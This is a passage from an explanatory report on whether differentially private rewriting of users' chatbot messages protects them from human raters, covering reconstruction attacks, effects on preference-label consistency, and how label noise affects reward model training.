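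The attack can also use the surrounding words, which adds a third factor, the probability of seeing that context if x was the original. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so Tong and colleagues trained a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, to estimate whether a candidate fits its rewritten surroundings. In the nurse example, "night" and "shifts" would make "nurse" a more likely candidate than "professor".

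They tested the attacks on SanText+ and on CusText+, a version of CusText that likewise replaces only the words it treats as sensitive. The attacker knew each program's replacement probabilities and had 1,000 sentences of similar text. On film reviews rewritten by CusText+ at ε = 4, the attack without context recovered about 47% of the sensitive words, and the attack with context 50%. The best earlier attack recovered about 34%. An attacker who knew the true word frequencies could have reached about 52%.

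CusText chooses among 20 words. If all 20 were equally likely beforehand, a budget of 4 would guarantee that an attacker who sees only the output word is right at most 74% of the time. The measured rate is lower, but an attacker who recovers half of the sensitive words already has a good idea of what the user wrote.

SanText+ goes from strong to weak protection over a narrow range of ε. On film reviews, the attack without context recovered 18% of the words at ε = 2 and 84% at ε = 3.2. At ε = 3.2 the program probably leaves most words unchanged, so the attacker usually succeeds by guessing that the word they see is the original. Context helps the attacker more when ε is small. At ε = 2, it raised the best achievable success rate by about 30% relative to the attack without context.

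### Asking a language model to restore the text

A rater is more likely to paste the rewritten text into a chatbot than to calculate probabilities. In *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the original text this could recover. They rewrote 284 short Wikipedia passages with Feyisetan and colleagues' program, which adds noise to word embeddings, then gave the results to several models and asked for the originals.

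Pang and colleagues report a 94% success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at ε = 12, but they count an attack as successful if it recovers even one missing name, date, place or similar item. The table also gives the share of all missing items that the model recovered and the share of the items it supplied that were correct.

| ε per word | Passages with at least one item recovered | Missing items recovered | Supplied items that were correct |
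|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 1% | 2% |
| 8 | 77% | 27% | 30% |
| 12 | 94% | 56% | 55% |

At ε = 8, about 70% of the items the model supplied were wrong, and someone who did not know the original would have trouble telling which were correct.

The passages are also easier to restore than a private message would be. In one example, the program changed the "59th edition" of the Eurovision Song Contest to the "31st page" and scrambled the location. ChatGPT-4 restored both the number and the location, Copenhagen, because these are public facts about the 2014 contest. No model could recover the nurse's city in the same way. Pang and colleagues assume that the passages were in the models' training data.

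They also tested older public models on texts outside the models' training data, after training them on pairs of rewritten and original texts. At ε = 12, OPT-6.7B recovered 18% of the missing items in unfamiliar Wikipedia passages and 19% in passages from its training data, so familiarity made little difference to that model. But it recovered far less than Claude did, and the experiments can't show how much of Claude's advantage came from memory rather than greater ability.

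Attacks on DP-Prompt succeeded less often, at about 31% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the lowest temperature. The success rate counts only items that the rewriting removed, and the paraphrases kept most items, so the lower rate is not a sign of better privacy. One paraphrase of the Eurovision passage still gave the year, the city, the winning song and the singer.

*Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting every personal fact that a model can still work out, whether or not the text states it. The attacker, Claude Sonnet 4.5, looked for 15 kinds of fact, including occupation, location and relationships, about every person in a text. After GPT-4.1 paraphrased short online posts with DP-Prompt, the attacker could still recover about 87% of the facts. Averaged over six models and two kinds of text, DP-Prompt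 gave the weakest protection of the four methods tested.

### Restoring the text as protection

Reconstruction can also work in the user's favour. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* tested four programs that rewrite text word by word, using restaurant and business reviews, posts from a mental health forum, and emails from the energy company Enron. The attacker knew the program and its privacy budget, and used four language models to try to restore the texts, giving them three other pairs of original and rewritten texts as examples.

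The restored texts were almost always closer in meaning to the originals, but this does not always mean that the model had recovered the user's words. With Feyisetan and colleagues' program at ε = 1 per word, Llama 3.3 raised the average similarity of the mental health posts to their originals from 0.08 to 0.41. The researchers also ranked all the posts by similarity to test how easily each rewritten post could be matched to its original. The correct match was on average 41% of the way down the list both before and after the restoration. Llama had probably written plausible posts about mental health without recovering what each person had said.

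At ε = 10, the model recovered something specific. The correct match moved up from 30% of the way down the list to 14%. These figures are averages over many posts, and the privacy budget for a post of average length was about 3,000.

The researchers propose that a company restore the text before releasing it. This is post-processing, so it leaves the privacy guarantee intact. Restoring the text can also remove traces of the writer's style and change the text's length.

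On the reviews, restoring the rewritten text with GPT-4o mini made authors much harder to identify at small privacy budgets. At ε = 1, an attacker who had trained a classifier on similarly processed reviews identified the authors of 73.5% of the rewritten reviews, but only 25.6% after restoration. At ε = 20, restoration lowered the rate only from 84% to 76.5%. When the attacker had trained on ordinary text, restoration could make authors easier to identify. At ε = 10, that attacker identified the authors of 12% of the rewritten Enron emails before restoration and 23% after. This attacker more closely resembles a rater who has samples of a known person's writing but no access to the company's program.

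The restored emails also contain mistakes that read fluently. In one original, the writer says they have class all day on Saturday. SanText's version at ε = 3 contains the words "hannibal" and "headache", and GPT-4o mini turned these into "poor Hannibal got a terrible headache that Saturday". Restoring the mental health posts made them less useful for sorting by condition in 17 of 18 tests with the two commercial models.

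### What survives of the nurse's message

Suppose a program that chooses from small sets of related words, as CusText does, produces this invented version:

> I'm a night porter in Derby and was diagnosed with narcolepsy last month. How do I tell my supervisor without losing my shifts?

The program has changed five of the 23 words. The table shows what each kind of rater might learn.

| Fact | Curious rater | Assisted rater |
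|---|---|---|
| Occupation | works nights, apparently as a porter | a short list of jobs that includes nurse |
| City | apparently Derby | a short list of cities that includes Leeds |
| Illness | a new diagnosis, apparently narcolepsy | a short list of conditions that includes epilepsy |
| Timing | recent | recent |
| The manager does not know | yes | yes |
| The user fears losing work | yes | yes |

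The changes hide the exact job, city and illness from the curious rater, who may believe the false ones. But the rater can still tell that someone who works nights has a new diagnosis and is keeping it from their manager. That information is spread across many words, so replacing a few doesn't remove it.

Oh and colleagues found the same weakness in masking. In court judgments, an automatic tagger hid 99.7% of the details that directly identify someone, such as names, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 could still infer about two-thirds of the personal facts. The judgments average almost 4,000 characters, so they contain far more context than the nurse's message, but a long chatbot conversation might contain as much.

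A rater who knows the user can test a suspicion about who wrote the conversation. Suppose the rater's cousin has mentioned a night nurse in Leeds who recently had a seizure at work. If the rater also knows the program's word sets, they can check whether "nurse" shares a set with "porter", "Leeds" with "Derby" and "epilepsy" with "narcolepsy". All three pairs would match, which is unlikely by chance, so the changed words would support the rater's suspicion.

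If a program replaced many more words with unrelated ones, this check would be harder, but the rater would also lose the story needed to judge the replies.

### How much the attackers knew

These attackers had advantages that most raters lack. Tong and colleagues' attacker knew the exact replacement probabilities and had text similar to the target. When the researchers used film reviews to prepare their new attacks on questions and passages from another dataset, the attacks did only about as well as older ones. A contractor who sees a few hundred unrelated messages and has no originals to compare them with is in an even weaker position.

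A company should not rely on the rater's ignorance for long. Many of the programs are public, and a rater who learns which one the company uses can run it on their own sentences to make example pairs. The attack in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* needed only three pairs. The strongest language models in these reconstruction tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and a rater who saved the rewritten text could try again with a better one. The formal guarantee still holds in all of these cases.

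Another defence is that restored text is often plausible but wrong, as it was in most of Pang and colleagues' results at ε = 8. This protects a user from a stranger, who cannot check the guesses, but much less from someone who knows the user and only has to check whether one guess fits what they already know.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues developed a program that randomly replaces single characters. They expect a language model to repair common words but fail on rare ones, such as surnames and phone numbers, which are usually the sensitive ones. In their tests on medical records and Enron emails, the models restored "cbrr/MpondenXe" to "correspondence" but turned a damaged "Harlan" into "Halld". Overall, the models recovered sensitive words at close to the rate expected for random strings of characters.

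That result covers identifiers, but the nurse's most sensitive word, "epilepsy", is an ordinary word. At ε = 5 per character, the middle of the range that Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend, about five of its eight letters would stay unchanged on average. The program might print "eRil%p$y", which a curious rater could probably read without help.

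## Whether a label given on rewritten text fits the original

A company that hides the nurse's diagnosis still needs raters to prefer the reply they would have preferred on the original message. Label consistency is the probability that they do. Writing x for the original, z for the rewritten text and L for a rater's preference,

label consistency = Pr[L(z) = L(x)]

The probability accounts for both the rewriting program's random choices and the differences between raters. If the label on the original is right, the flip rate γ (the share of labels that are wrong) is one minus label consistency.

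### Why agreement between raters is not enough

A common check on label quality is to measure how often several raters agree on the same conversation, but this misses errors caused by rewriting because all the raters read the same wrong text. Suppose a program changes "epilepsy" to "hay fever" in the nurse's message, and reply A still warns about seizures and lost sleep. All five raters might well pick reply B, which would give perfect agreement but zero label consistency, because reply A is the better answer to the original message.

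Raters also disagree about original text, which lowers label consistency even if the rewriting does no harm. Suppose 75% of raters prefer reply A on the original message. If one random rater labelled the original and another labelled an identical copy, their labels would match with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. The majority votes of two panels of five would match about 81% of the time. A company needs this baseline before it can blame the rewriting for a low match rate, and it can measure the baseline only if some users agree to let people read their original messages.

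### Three ways to prepare a conversation for raters

The company has to decide how to handle the replies as well as the prompt. Suppose the program changes only the illness in the nurse's prompt, from "epilepsy" to "narcolepsy".

One option is to rewrite the prompt and both replies, and attach the rater's label to the originals. The guarantee then covers everything the rater reads, but the replies use far more of the privacy budget than the prompt does. With a 23-word prompt and two 150-word replies, the program has to rewrite 323 words instead of 23. If it uses randomised response with an epsilon of 10.8 per word, which leaves about half of the words unchanged, the total epsilon rises from 249 to about 3,500.

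If the program rewrites each word independently, the prompt and the replies may also stop matching. Suppose "epilepsy" becomes "narcolepsy" in the prompt and "asthma" in reply A. Reply A now seems to discuss a different illness, so a sensible rater picks reply B, and the company records B as the better answer to the nurse's original message. If "epilepsy" becomes "narcolepsy" in both places, and "seizures" becomes a word that fits narcolepsy, the rater still picks A and the label is right.

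Such matches are rare unless the program keeps the original word. With randomised response at 10.8 per word, the illness in the prompt matches a given mention of it in reply A about a quarter of the time, almost always because both are still "epilepsy". If the program instead chooses from a set of 20 related words, keeping the original 19% of the time and picking each of the others equally often, the two words match about 7% of the time, and in half of those cases both are the original. So the labels are most reliable when the rater has read the real diagnosis.

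If the program drew one replacement for "epilepsy" and used it throughout, the text would stay coherent, but the pattern of repeated words would come directly from the original, and the stated budget would not cover it. Rewriting the replies also changes qualities that raters should judge. For example, the Project Lily reviewers look for condescension, and a condescending reply may sound quite different once paraphrased.

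If the company rewrites only the prompt, because that is the only part the user wrote, the protection fails. Reply A mentions epilepsy and night work, so the rater can read the diagnosis there, however small the ε used for the prompt. A reply about seizures is far more likely to follow the nurse's message than to follow a request for a sourdough recipe, and nothing limits the ratio between the two probabilities.

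The labels are unreliable too. The rater sees a prompt about narcolepsy, but reply A is about epilepsy. A rater who believes the prompt picks reply B, because A seems to be about the wrong illness. To pick A, the correct choice, the rater has to realise that a program altered the prompt and infer from the reply that the user asked about epilepsy, which the program was supposed to hide.

The company can avoid both problems by having the chatbot write new replies to the rewritten prompt. This is post-processing, so it uses no more of the privacy budget. One new reply gives advice specific to narcolepsy and night work, and the other offers general encouragement. The rater prefers the specific one, and that label is correct for the prompt and replies the rater saw.

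A label given on a rewritten prompt belongs with that prompt in the training data. If the company attached it to the original message, it would train the reward model to score advice about narcolepsy as a good answer to someone with epilepsy. The company also gives up having raters judge the replies users received, so if the nurse had clicked thumbs-down on a reply, no rater would find out what was wrong with it.

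Label consistency does not apply directly when the replies are newly written for the rewritten prompt, because nobody has compared them as answers to the original message. It matters more whether a user might plausibly send the rewritten prompt, as with "diagnosed with narcolepsy" but not "diagnosed with tractor". A chatbot would probably respond to the second by asking what the user meant, so the rater would choose between two requests for clarification. Even a sound label on that pair could teach the reward model nothing about replying to people newly diagnosed with an illness.

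The table shows when A and B swap places. The choices are what a careful rater would probably make.

| What the rater reads | Likely choice | Right for the original? | Diagnosis exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt and replies | A | yes | yes |
| All rewritten, "narcolepsy" in both the prompt and A | A | yes | no |
| All rewritten, "narcolepsy" in the prompt and "asthma" in A | B | no | no |
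| Only the prompt rewritten, rater believes the prompt | B | no | yes |
| Only the prompt rewritten, rater believes the reply | A | yes | yes |
| New replies to the "narcolepsy" prompt | new specific reply | right for the new pair | no |
| New replies to "diagnosed with tractor" | the clearer request for clarification | right for the new pair | no |

*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how false details in a prompt affect the reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered original and altered versions of 384 prompts, each of which originally contained five sensitive statements, and a reward model scored the replies. The alterations did not use differential privacy.

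When the user wanted a specific task done, replacing a health detail with a false one lowered the score by 14 points more than leaving it out did. When the user wanted a more personal conversation, the false detail scored 1.6 points higher than the omission. Liu and colleagues think the false detail let the model keep an empathetic tone. The nurse wants both sympathy and correct advice, so a reply to a prompt with the wrong illness might have the right tone but the wrong facts. This does no harm if the company trains on the rewritten prompt and its reply together, but it is another reason not to attach the label to the original prompt.

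### Crowdworkers labelling rewritten texts

The most direct evidence on human labels comes from Mouhammad, Daxenberger and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing on Sensitive Data with Privacy-Preserving Text Rewriting*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to answer a yes-or-no question about short texts:

- whether a request about flights (ATIS) asks for a fare
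- whether a command to a voice assistant (Snips) adds something to a playlist
- whether the title of a TripAdvisor hotel review is positive

Each dataset came with correct labels. The researchers replaced names, places, dates, times and contact details with placeholders, rewrote the texts with differential privacy, or did both in that order. For the rewriting, they used the autoencoder from DP-Rewrite, the corrected version of ADePT, with Gaussian noise and δ = 10^−4. They set ε to 10,000, the smallest value at which the output was still minimally useful.

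Five workers labelled each text. A program called MACE, which estimates how reliable each worker is, combined their answers into one label. The table gives the F1 scores of these labels. F1 is high only if the workers find most of the "yes" texts and are usually right when they answer "yes".

| Text shown to workers | Flight requests | Voice commands | Hotel titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details replaced | 0.949 | 0.991 | 0.932 |
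| Rewritten at ε = 10,000 | 0.549 | 0.935 | 0.698 |
| Both | 0.377 | 0.828 | 0.588 |

The workers labelled voice commands nearly as well after DP rewriting as after the simple replacement of personal details, but their labels for flight requests were much worse. These scores only approximate label consistency, because the researchers compared the workers' labels with the datasets' own and had no workers label the original texts. The high scores in the first row suggest that the workers would have made few mistakes on the originals.

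Replacing personal details kept the labels accurate partly because it often left the text unchanged. The program changed no words in about 48% of the voice commands and 36% of the hotel titles. In one flight request, it masked Indianapolis but missed Memphis.

Mouhammad and colleagues tested how the privacy budget affects the labels. They had three workers label texts rewritten at ε = 3,333 and compared the results with three labels per text at ε = 10,000.

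| Budget | Flight requests | Voice commands | Hotel titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 3,333 | 0.229 | 0.519 | 0.426 |
| ε = 10,000 | 0.517 | 0.920 | 0.687 |

Even the smaller budget is far too large to guarantee any practical privacy. In these tests, the labels deteriorated at budgets well above those needed for a useful formal guarantee.

### Why the errors ran in one direction

The workers missed many texts that should have been labeled "yes", but rarely labeled one "yes" by mistake. At ε = 10,000, they marked 13.1% of the flight requests as asking for a fare, when the true share was 29.4%. The lower two rows of the next table are calculated from these shares and the three-worker F1 scores, on the assumption that the published shares come from the same labels as those scores. This seems likely because a share of 42.6% would make the five-worker score for voice commands arithmetically impossible.

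| | Flight requests | Voice commands | Hotel titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct share of "yes" | 29.4% | 50% | 50% |
| Workers' share of "yes" | 13.1% | 42.6% | 36.9% |
| "Yes" texts that workers found | 37% | 85% | 60% |
| Wrong labels overall | 21% | 7% | 27% |

The error rate for the flight requests was 21%, only 8 percentage points lower than the 29% someone would have got by answering "no" every time without reading anything.

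Mouhammad and colleagues trace the missed texts to the loss of what they call indicator words, which appear much more often in one class than in the other. For fares, these include "fare", "cost" and "cheapest". These words appeared 232 times in the original fare requests and 104 times after rewriting. In the other flight requests, their count barely changed, from 21 to 24. For playlists, the indicator words were "add" and "playlist", and their count in the playlist commands rose from 520 to 596.

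They attribute the difference to how common the words were. In the voice commands, two indicator words occurred 522 times between them, while in the flight requests 253 occurrences were spread over more indicator words. Fare requests also made up only 4.3% of the autoencoder's training texts, and the autoencoder tends to replace rare words with common ones. This tendency comes from the autoencoder, since the definition of differential privacy treats rare and common words alike.

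In the hotel titles, the indicator words were negative. Rewriting raised their number in positive titles from 5 to 48 and lowered it in the other titles from 142 to 118. One rewritten title began "good location - with dirty hotel stay" and ended in unrelated words. The instructions for the hotel task probably made the errors more one-sided, because they told workers to answer "Not Positive" whenever they could not tell.

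The similarity of the two classes mattered too. Changing "How much" to "What" in "How much is the cheapest flight from Pittsburgh to Baltimore?" turns a question about fares into one about flights, which belongs to the other class. Commands to add a song to a playlist look much less like the other voice commands, so they can lose several words and still be recognisable.

The nurse's message has the same weakness as the fare requests. "Epilepsy" is rarer than "manager" or "tell", so a program of this kind is more likely to remove it. Without it, the rater may well prefer reply B, as if a filter had masked the illness. The wrong labels would then tend to favour general replies over specific ones, and collecting more labels would not average this out.

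### Three rewritings against one

If each rewriting loses different words, a company could try to recover the right label by having workers read several versions. Mouhammad and colleagues tested this with three rewritings of each text at ε = 3,333 and three workers per version. By basic composition, the three versions have a total ε of 9,999, almost the same as one rewriting at 10,000. They combined the labels within each version using MACE and then took a majority vote across versions.

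| Texts and labels | Flight requests | Voice commands | Hotel titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rewriting at ε = 3,333, three labels | 0.229 | 0.519 | 0.426 |
| Three rewritings at ε = 3,333, nine labels, majority vote | 0.180 | 0.519 | 0.350 |
| Three rewritings at ε = 3,333, nine labels, any "yes" counts | 0.448 | 0.799 | 0.638 |
| One rewriting at ε = 10,000, three labels | 0.517 | 0.920 | 0.687 |

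The majority vote did no better than a single version at the same ε, and it did worse on two of the datasets. For example, if workers recognise a fare request in 30% of its rewritten versions, the chance that they recognise it in at least two of three is only 21.6%, so the vote makes errors more frequent. The chance that they recognise it in at least one of three is 65.7%, which is why counting a text as "yes" if any of the nine labels was "yes" worked much better.

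Even that rule did worse than a single rewriting at ε = 10,000, which needed only a third as many labels. The comparison also favors the rule, because the researchers designed it after seeing which way the errors ran. A company could not easily adapt it to preference labels. It would have to count the more specific reply as better whenever any rater chose it, on the assumption that rewriting hurts that reply more, so specific replies would win even when they were bad.

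Labelling rewritten text is probably also harder than these experiments suggest. Mouhammad and colleagues had to drop half of the datasets they first chose because DP rewriting did not work well enough on them. They add that a simple program that looks for indicator words might have handled the remaining tasks. Each autoencoder had also trained on other texts from the dataset it was rewriting, an advantage that had made a large difference in the DP-Rewrite tests.

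### When agreement rises and the labels shift

Haralabopoulos and Anagnostopoulos (2022), in *Privacy-Aware Crowd Labelling for Machine Learning Tasks*, found both high agreement and poor consistency in an experiment that did not use differential privacy. They asked crowdworkers to name the main emotion in sentences from a book, a news site and social media. One group read the sentence, a second read its words in random order, a third saw only a table that scored each word for eight emotions, and a fourth saw the same scores as coloured squares.

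Workers agreed more about the tables and colours than about the sentences, probably because picking the largest number or strongest colour is easier than interpreting a sentence. A company that looked only at agreement would therefore have preferred the tables. But the labels given on tables and colours correlated only weakly with those from workers who had read the text. The correlations were between 0 and 0.07 with one emotion dictionary, and between 0.09 and 0.21 with a better one. The first dictionary links many words to joy, and "joy" became a very common answer.

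Agreement does not always rise when text becomes harder to read. Meisenbacher, Christopher and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models for Differentially Private Text Generation*, showed 294 people texts alongside three rewritings by DP-BART, DP-Prompt or DP-MLM, and asked which rewriting was most acceptable. Their agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Many complained that they could not understand the rewritings, and some said they had picked the least bad one. The participants could at least read the original, which a rater could not. They were also choosing between rewritings, so the survey does not show which of two chatbot replies they would have preferred.

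The researchers then trained DP-BART's decoder on these preferences. This brought its output closer in meaning to the originals, mainly at the smallest privacy budget they tested, 250. On mental health posts at that budget, the best version reached a similarity of 0.46, where 1 means identical, so a rater would still be missing much of what each person wrote.

Users also seem to dislike garbled text. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating User Perspectives on Differentially Private Text Privatization*, asked 721 people how strongly a program should rewrite a health message before a company stored it. Although the instructions explained that the rewriting would not affect the reply, people tended to choose weaker privacy when the rewritten text was incoherent.

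### From topic labels to preference labels

No published study appears to have tested whether people give the same preferences on DP-rewritten conversations as on the originals. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) reviews earlier methods for private alignment, and the ones it describes protect the labels, the training process or, through synthetic prompts, the users' instructions. None shows raters a rewritten copy of each user's own prompt.

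The missing experiment would not be hard to run. One panel would label pairs of replies to original prompts from users who had consented, a second would label the same originals to give a baseline, and a third would label the rewritten versions. With 1,000 pairs, the researchers could measure label consistency to within about three percentage points. Until somebody does this, rewriting can only be judged from related evidence.

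Rewriting probably reduces the reliability of preference labels more than that of topic labels. A worker can recognise a playlist command from one surviving word, but a rater comparing two replies has to check each against several details of the prompt. If four details matter and each survives independently with probability 0.9, all four survive only 66% of the time.

Knowing more about a user can also reverse a preference. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) introduced more than 20,000 examples in which the better of two replies depends entirely on an added piece of context, and for every context there is another that reverses the preference. GPT-4 Turbo generated the examples to produce these reversals, so they can't be used to estimate how often reversals happen in real conversations.

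Health advice is probably one of the worst cases. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate the safety of chatbot replies to questions about health and money. Without information about the user, the model rated the replies about 5 out of 7 on average, or "safe". With the information that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of chronic illness, debt and isolation together, it rated the same replies about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". The model scored replies one at a time, but a human rater could easily make the same mistake with the nurse, because advice to stay calm and be honest looks harmless to a rater who doesn't know that night shifts could bring on a seizure.

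The best evidence from human judges is less alarming. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, asked people to compare replies from three pairs of chatbots, with and without extra information about what the user wanted. When the replies stayed the same, giving judges this information didn't change the winner of any pair, though it sometimes narrowed the margin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat Llama 3.1 405B by 59% to 38% without the information and by 46% to 36% with it, and ties rose from 4% to 18%. When language models did the judging, the winner changed in all three pairs.

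Many individual reversals could have cancelled out in those totals, each of which covers at most 100 questions. The comparison also tests missing information, whereas a rewritten prompt may contain false information. Malaviya and colleagues also found that judges without the extra information more often gave reasons to do with style, length or tone. A reward model trained on rewritten prompts might therefore learn more about these qualities and less about whether a reply helps.

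*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models and their training data, reports the most optimistic result. The developers removed personal details from preference pairs or replaced them with neutral placeholders, and the models still preferred the same replies at least 99.4% of the time. But most of the details were incidental, such as ages, birthdates or fictional usernames, so the test provides little evidence about details that affect the right answer. The pairs also seem to come from the models' own training data, so the models may have memorized some of the answers. The test involved neither human raters nor differential privacy.

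Whether a preference stays the same after rewriting should depend on what makes one reply better than the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, one can split the score difference r(A) − r(B) into g, which anyone can see without knowing the user, such as rudeness or a factual error, and s, which reflects how well each reply fits the user's circumstances. Suppose rewriting removes s and leaves g unchanged.

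| | g | s | Raters who pick A on the original | Raters who pick A without s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is rude and A fits the user better | 2 | 1 | 95% | 88% |
| B is slightly smoother but A fits the user much better | −0.5 | 1.6 | 75% | 38% |

In the first case, most raters still choose A. In the second, which resembles the nurse's two replies, the majority moves to B. One rater's label on the rewritten text would then match another's on the original only 44% of the time, compared with 62.5% for two raters who both read the original. This assumption is still favourable for a company that also rewrites the replies, since scrambling a rude reply may remove its rudeness.

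A large, obvious difference in quality between two replies may survive rewriting, but labels on such pairs help the company least. A reward model with some training probably already gives a rude reply a low score, so a label that confirms this hardly changes the model. The company needs people mainly to compare replies of similar quality, and many of those comparisons depend on details that rewriting removes.

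## How much label error a reward model can absorb

Companies that train reward models on human judgements already use many wrong labels. If rewriting conversations adds more, a company may be able to compensate by collecting more labels, as long as the errors are random. But errors caused by rewriting probably keep favouring the same kind of reply, and collecting more labels would not correct that.

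### The cost of random flips

Suppose a share p of raters prefer reply A on the original message, and each label then flips with probability γ, whatever the prompt and the replies. The share of recorded labels that favour A is

p′ = (1 − γ)p + γ(1 − p)

Here (1 − γ)p is the share of raters who chose A and whose labels did not flip, and γ(1 − p) is the share who chose B and whose labels did. The gap between the two replies was originally p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. After the flips it is

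2p′ − 1 = (1 − 2γ)(2p − 1)

Flipping each preference label with probability γ multiplies the gap between the two replies' expected win rates by 1 − 2γ, so the better reply still has the higher expected win rate as long as γ is below one half.

With more labels, the company can detect a smaller gap just as reliably. The random error in a share measured from n labels is proportional to 1/√n. If the gap is only 1 − 2γ times as large, the error must shrink by the same factor, so the company needs about 1/(1 − 2γ)² times as many labels. This estimate is accurate for closely matched replies and somewhat too low for one-sided comparisons.

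The table applies this to a pair of replies like the nurse's, where 75% of raters would choose A if they saw the original message. The last column gives the score difference that a Bradley–Terry reward model would learn from unlimited labels.

| Flip rate γ | Labels needed | Share of labels for A | Score difference learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 75% | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 70% | 0.85 |
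| 0.2 | 2.8 times | 65% | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 6.25 times | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 55% | 0.20 |
| 0.45 | 100 times | 52.5% | 0.10 |

Reply A scores higher in every row. With enough labels, the reward model would still rank the two replies correctly at a flip rate of 45%, but the difference between their scores would be less than a tenth of what it would be with no flipped labels.

Any errors from rewriting add to those raters already make. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. If two people err independently and equally often, 63% agreement means that each is wrong about a quarter of the time. When errors are independent, their shrinking factors multiply. If a quarter of labels are already wrong and rewriting flips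 another 20% at random, the combined factor is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3, equivalent to flipping 35% of labels. The company would then need 11 times as many labels as with perfect raters, compared with 4 times without rewriting.

### Flipping labels to protect the rater

Some companies may want to flip labels on purpose, to hide what each rater thought. With only two possible answers, randomised response keeps the true one with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so the flip rate is

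γ = 1/(1 + e^ε)

Randomised response, which flips some labels at random, gives the rater's choice a guarantee called label differential privacy. At ε = 1 the flip rate is 27%, and the company needs 4.7 times as many labels as it would without flipping. At ε = 0.1 the flip rate is 47.5%, and it needs about 400 times as many. Randomised response still does much less damage to choices than it would to messages. At ε = 1 it leaves 73% of the labels unchanged, but it would preserve almost none of a message's words.

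Ray Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, worked out how much error label flipping adds to reward models that score text by a weighted sum of d features. With n labels, the added error in the estimated weights is of order √(d/n)/(e^ε − 1), and no other method that randomises each label separately can improve on this order. If raters trust the company with their true choices, the company can add noise to the fitted model instead, and the extra error then falls in proportion to 1/n.

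Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat prompts as public, because prompts usually come from datasets anyone can already read, so their guarantee does not protect the nurse.

Later work also protects only the rater's choice. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025) derive the same rule for the number of labels: n labels flipped with probability γ are worth (1 − 2γ)²n ordinary ones. They trained a small Llama model on 38,821 preference pairs, which by this rule are worth about 97 ordinary pairs at ε = 0.1 and 22,500 at ε = 2. The model's win rate was 53.8% before any preference training, 53.0% after training at ε = 0.1, and 60.7% after training at ε = 2.

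In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) randomise the size and direction of each training step instead of the label, while keeping the average step the same as it would be without privacy. At ε = 1, a three-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked 63.6% of test pairs correctly, compared with 60.3% after ordinary label flipping and 64.8% without privacy. They state that protecting only the preference is not enough when the prompts are sensitive.

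### Why accuracy can hold while training suffers

Two studies from 2024 seem to disagree about how harmful random label flips are. Both used models that are small and old by current standards, so their exact thresholds are mostly of historical interest.

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred reply higher, was essentially unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped.

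Their results with 30% of labels flipped are less reassuring than that summary. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but guessing alone gives 50% accuracy. A model whose best accuracy is 70% would score about 55% if it kept 79% of that, which is only slightly better than chance.

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) examines the chatbot instead. The researchers took a large reward model's preferences as correct, flipped some of them, and trained a chatbot on the resulting labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. The win rate was the share of test prompts on which the large reward model scored the chatbot's reply after DPO higher than its reply before DPO.

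Gao and colleagues found that raising the label flip rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the flip rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. They therefore call alignment highly sensitive to noise, although training still helped at a flip rate of 45%.

The two sets of results are compatible. In both, the damage is modest at low flip rates and severe above about 40%, as the formula for the number of labels suggests. Compared with training on unflipped labels, the number needed rises from 1.6 to 2.8 times as many when the flip rate goes from 10% to 20%, and from 11 to 100 times as many when it goes from 35% to 45%.

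The studies also measured different things. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so it doesn't change as the score difference shrinks until random errors start to reverse the order. As Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the score differences in their models shrank and the predicted probabilities drifted towards 0.5. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences, because the chatbot's gain in score has to outweigh a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour.

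Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured both effects in the same two reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion), trained on a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 preference pairs. The reward margin, meaning the average score of the preferred replies minus that of the rejected ones, halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% at a flip rate of 30%.

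These figures roughly match the derivation, which predicts a halving point of 25% for closely matched replies and 15% for pairs on which 95% of raters agree.

Small changes in accuracy can also hide large changes in a model's rankings. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, but the model ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. Most of its new mistakes were offset by pairs that it now happened to rank correctly.

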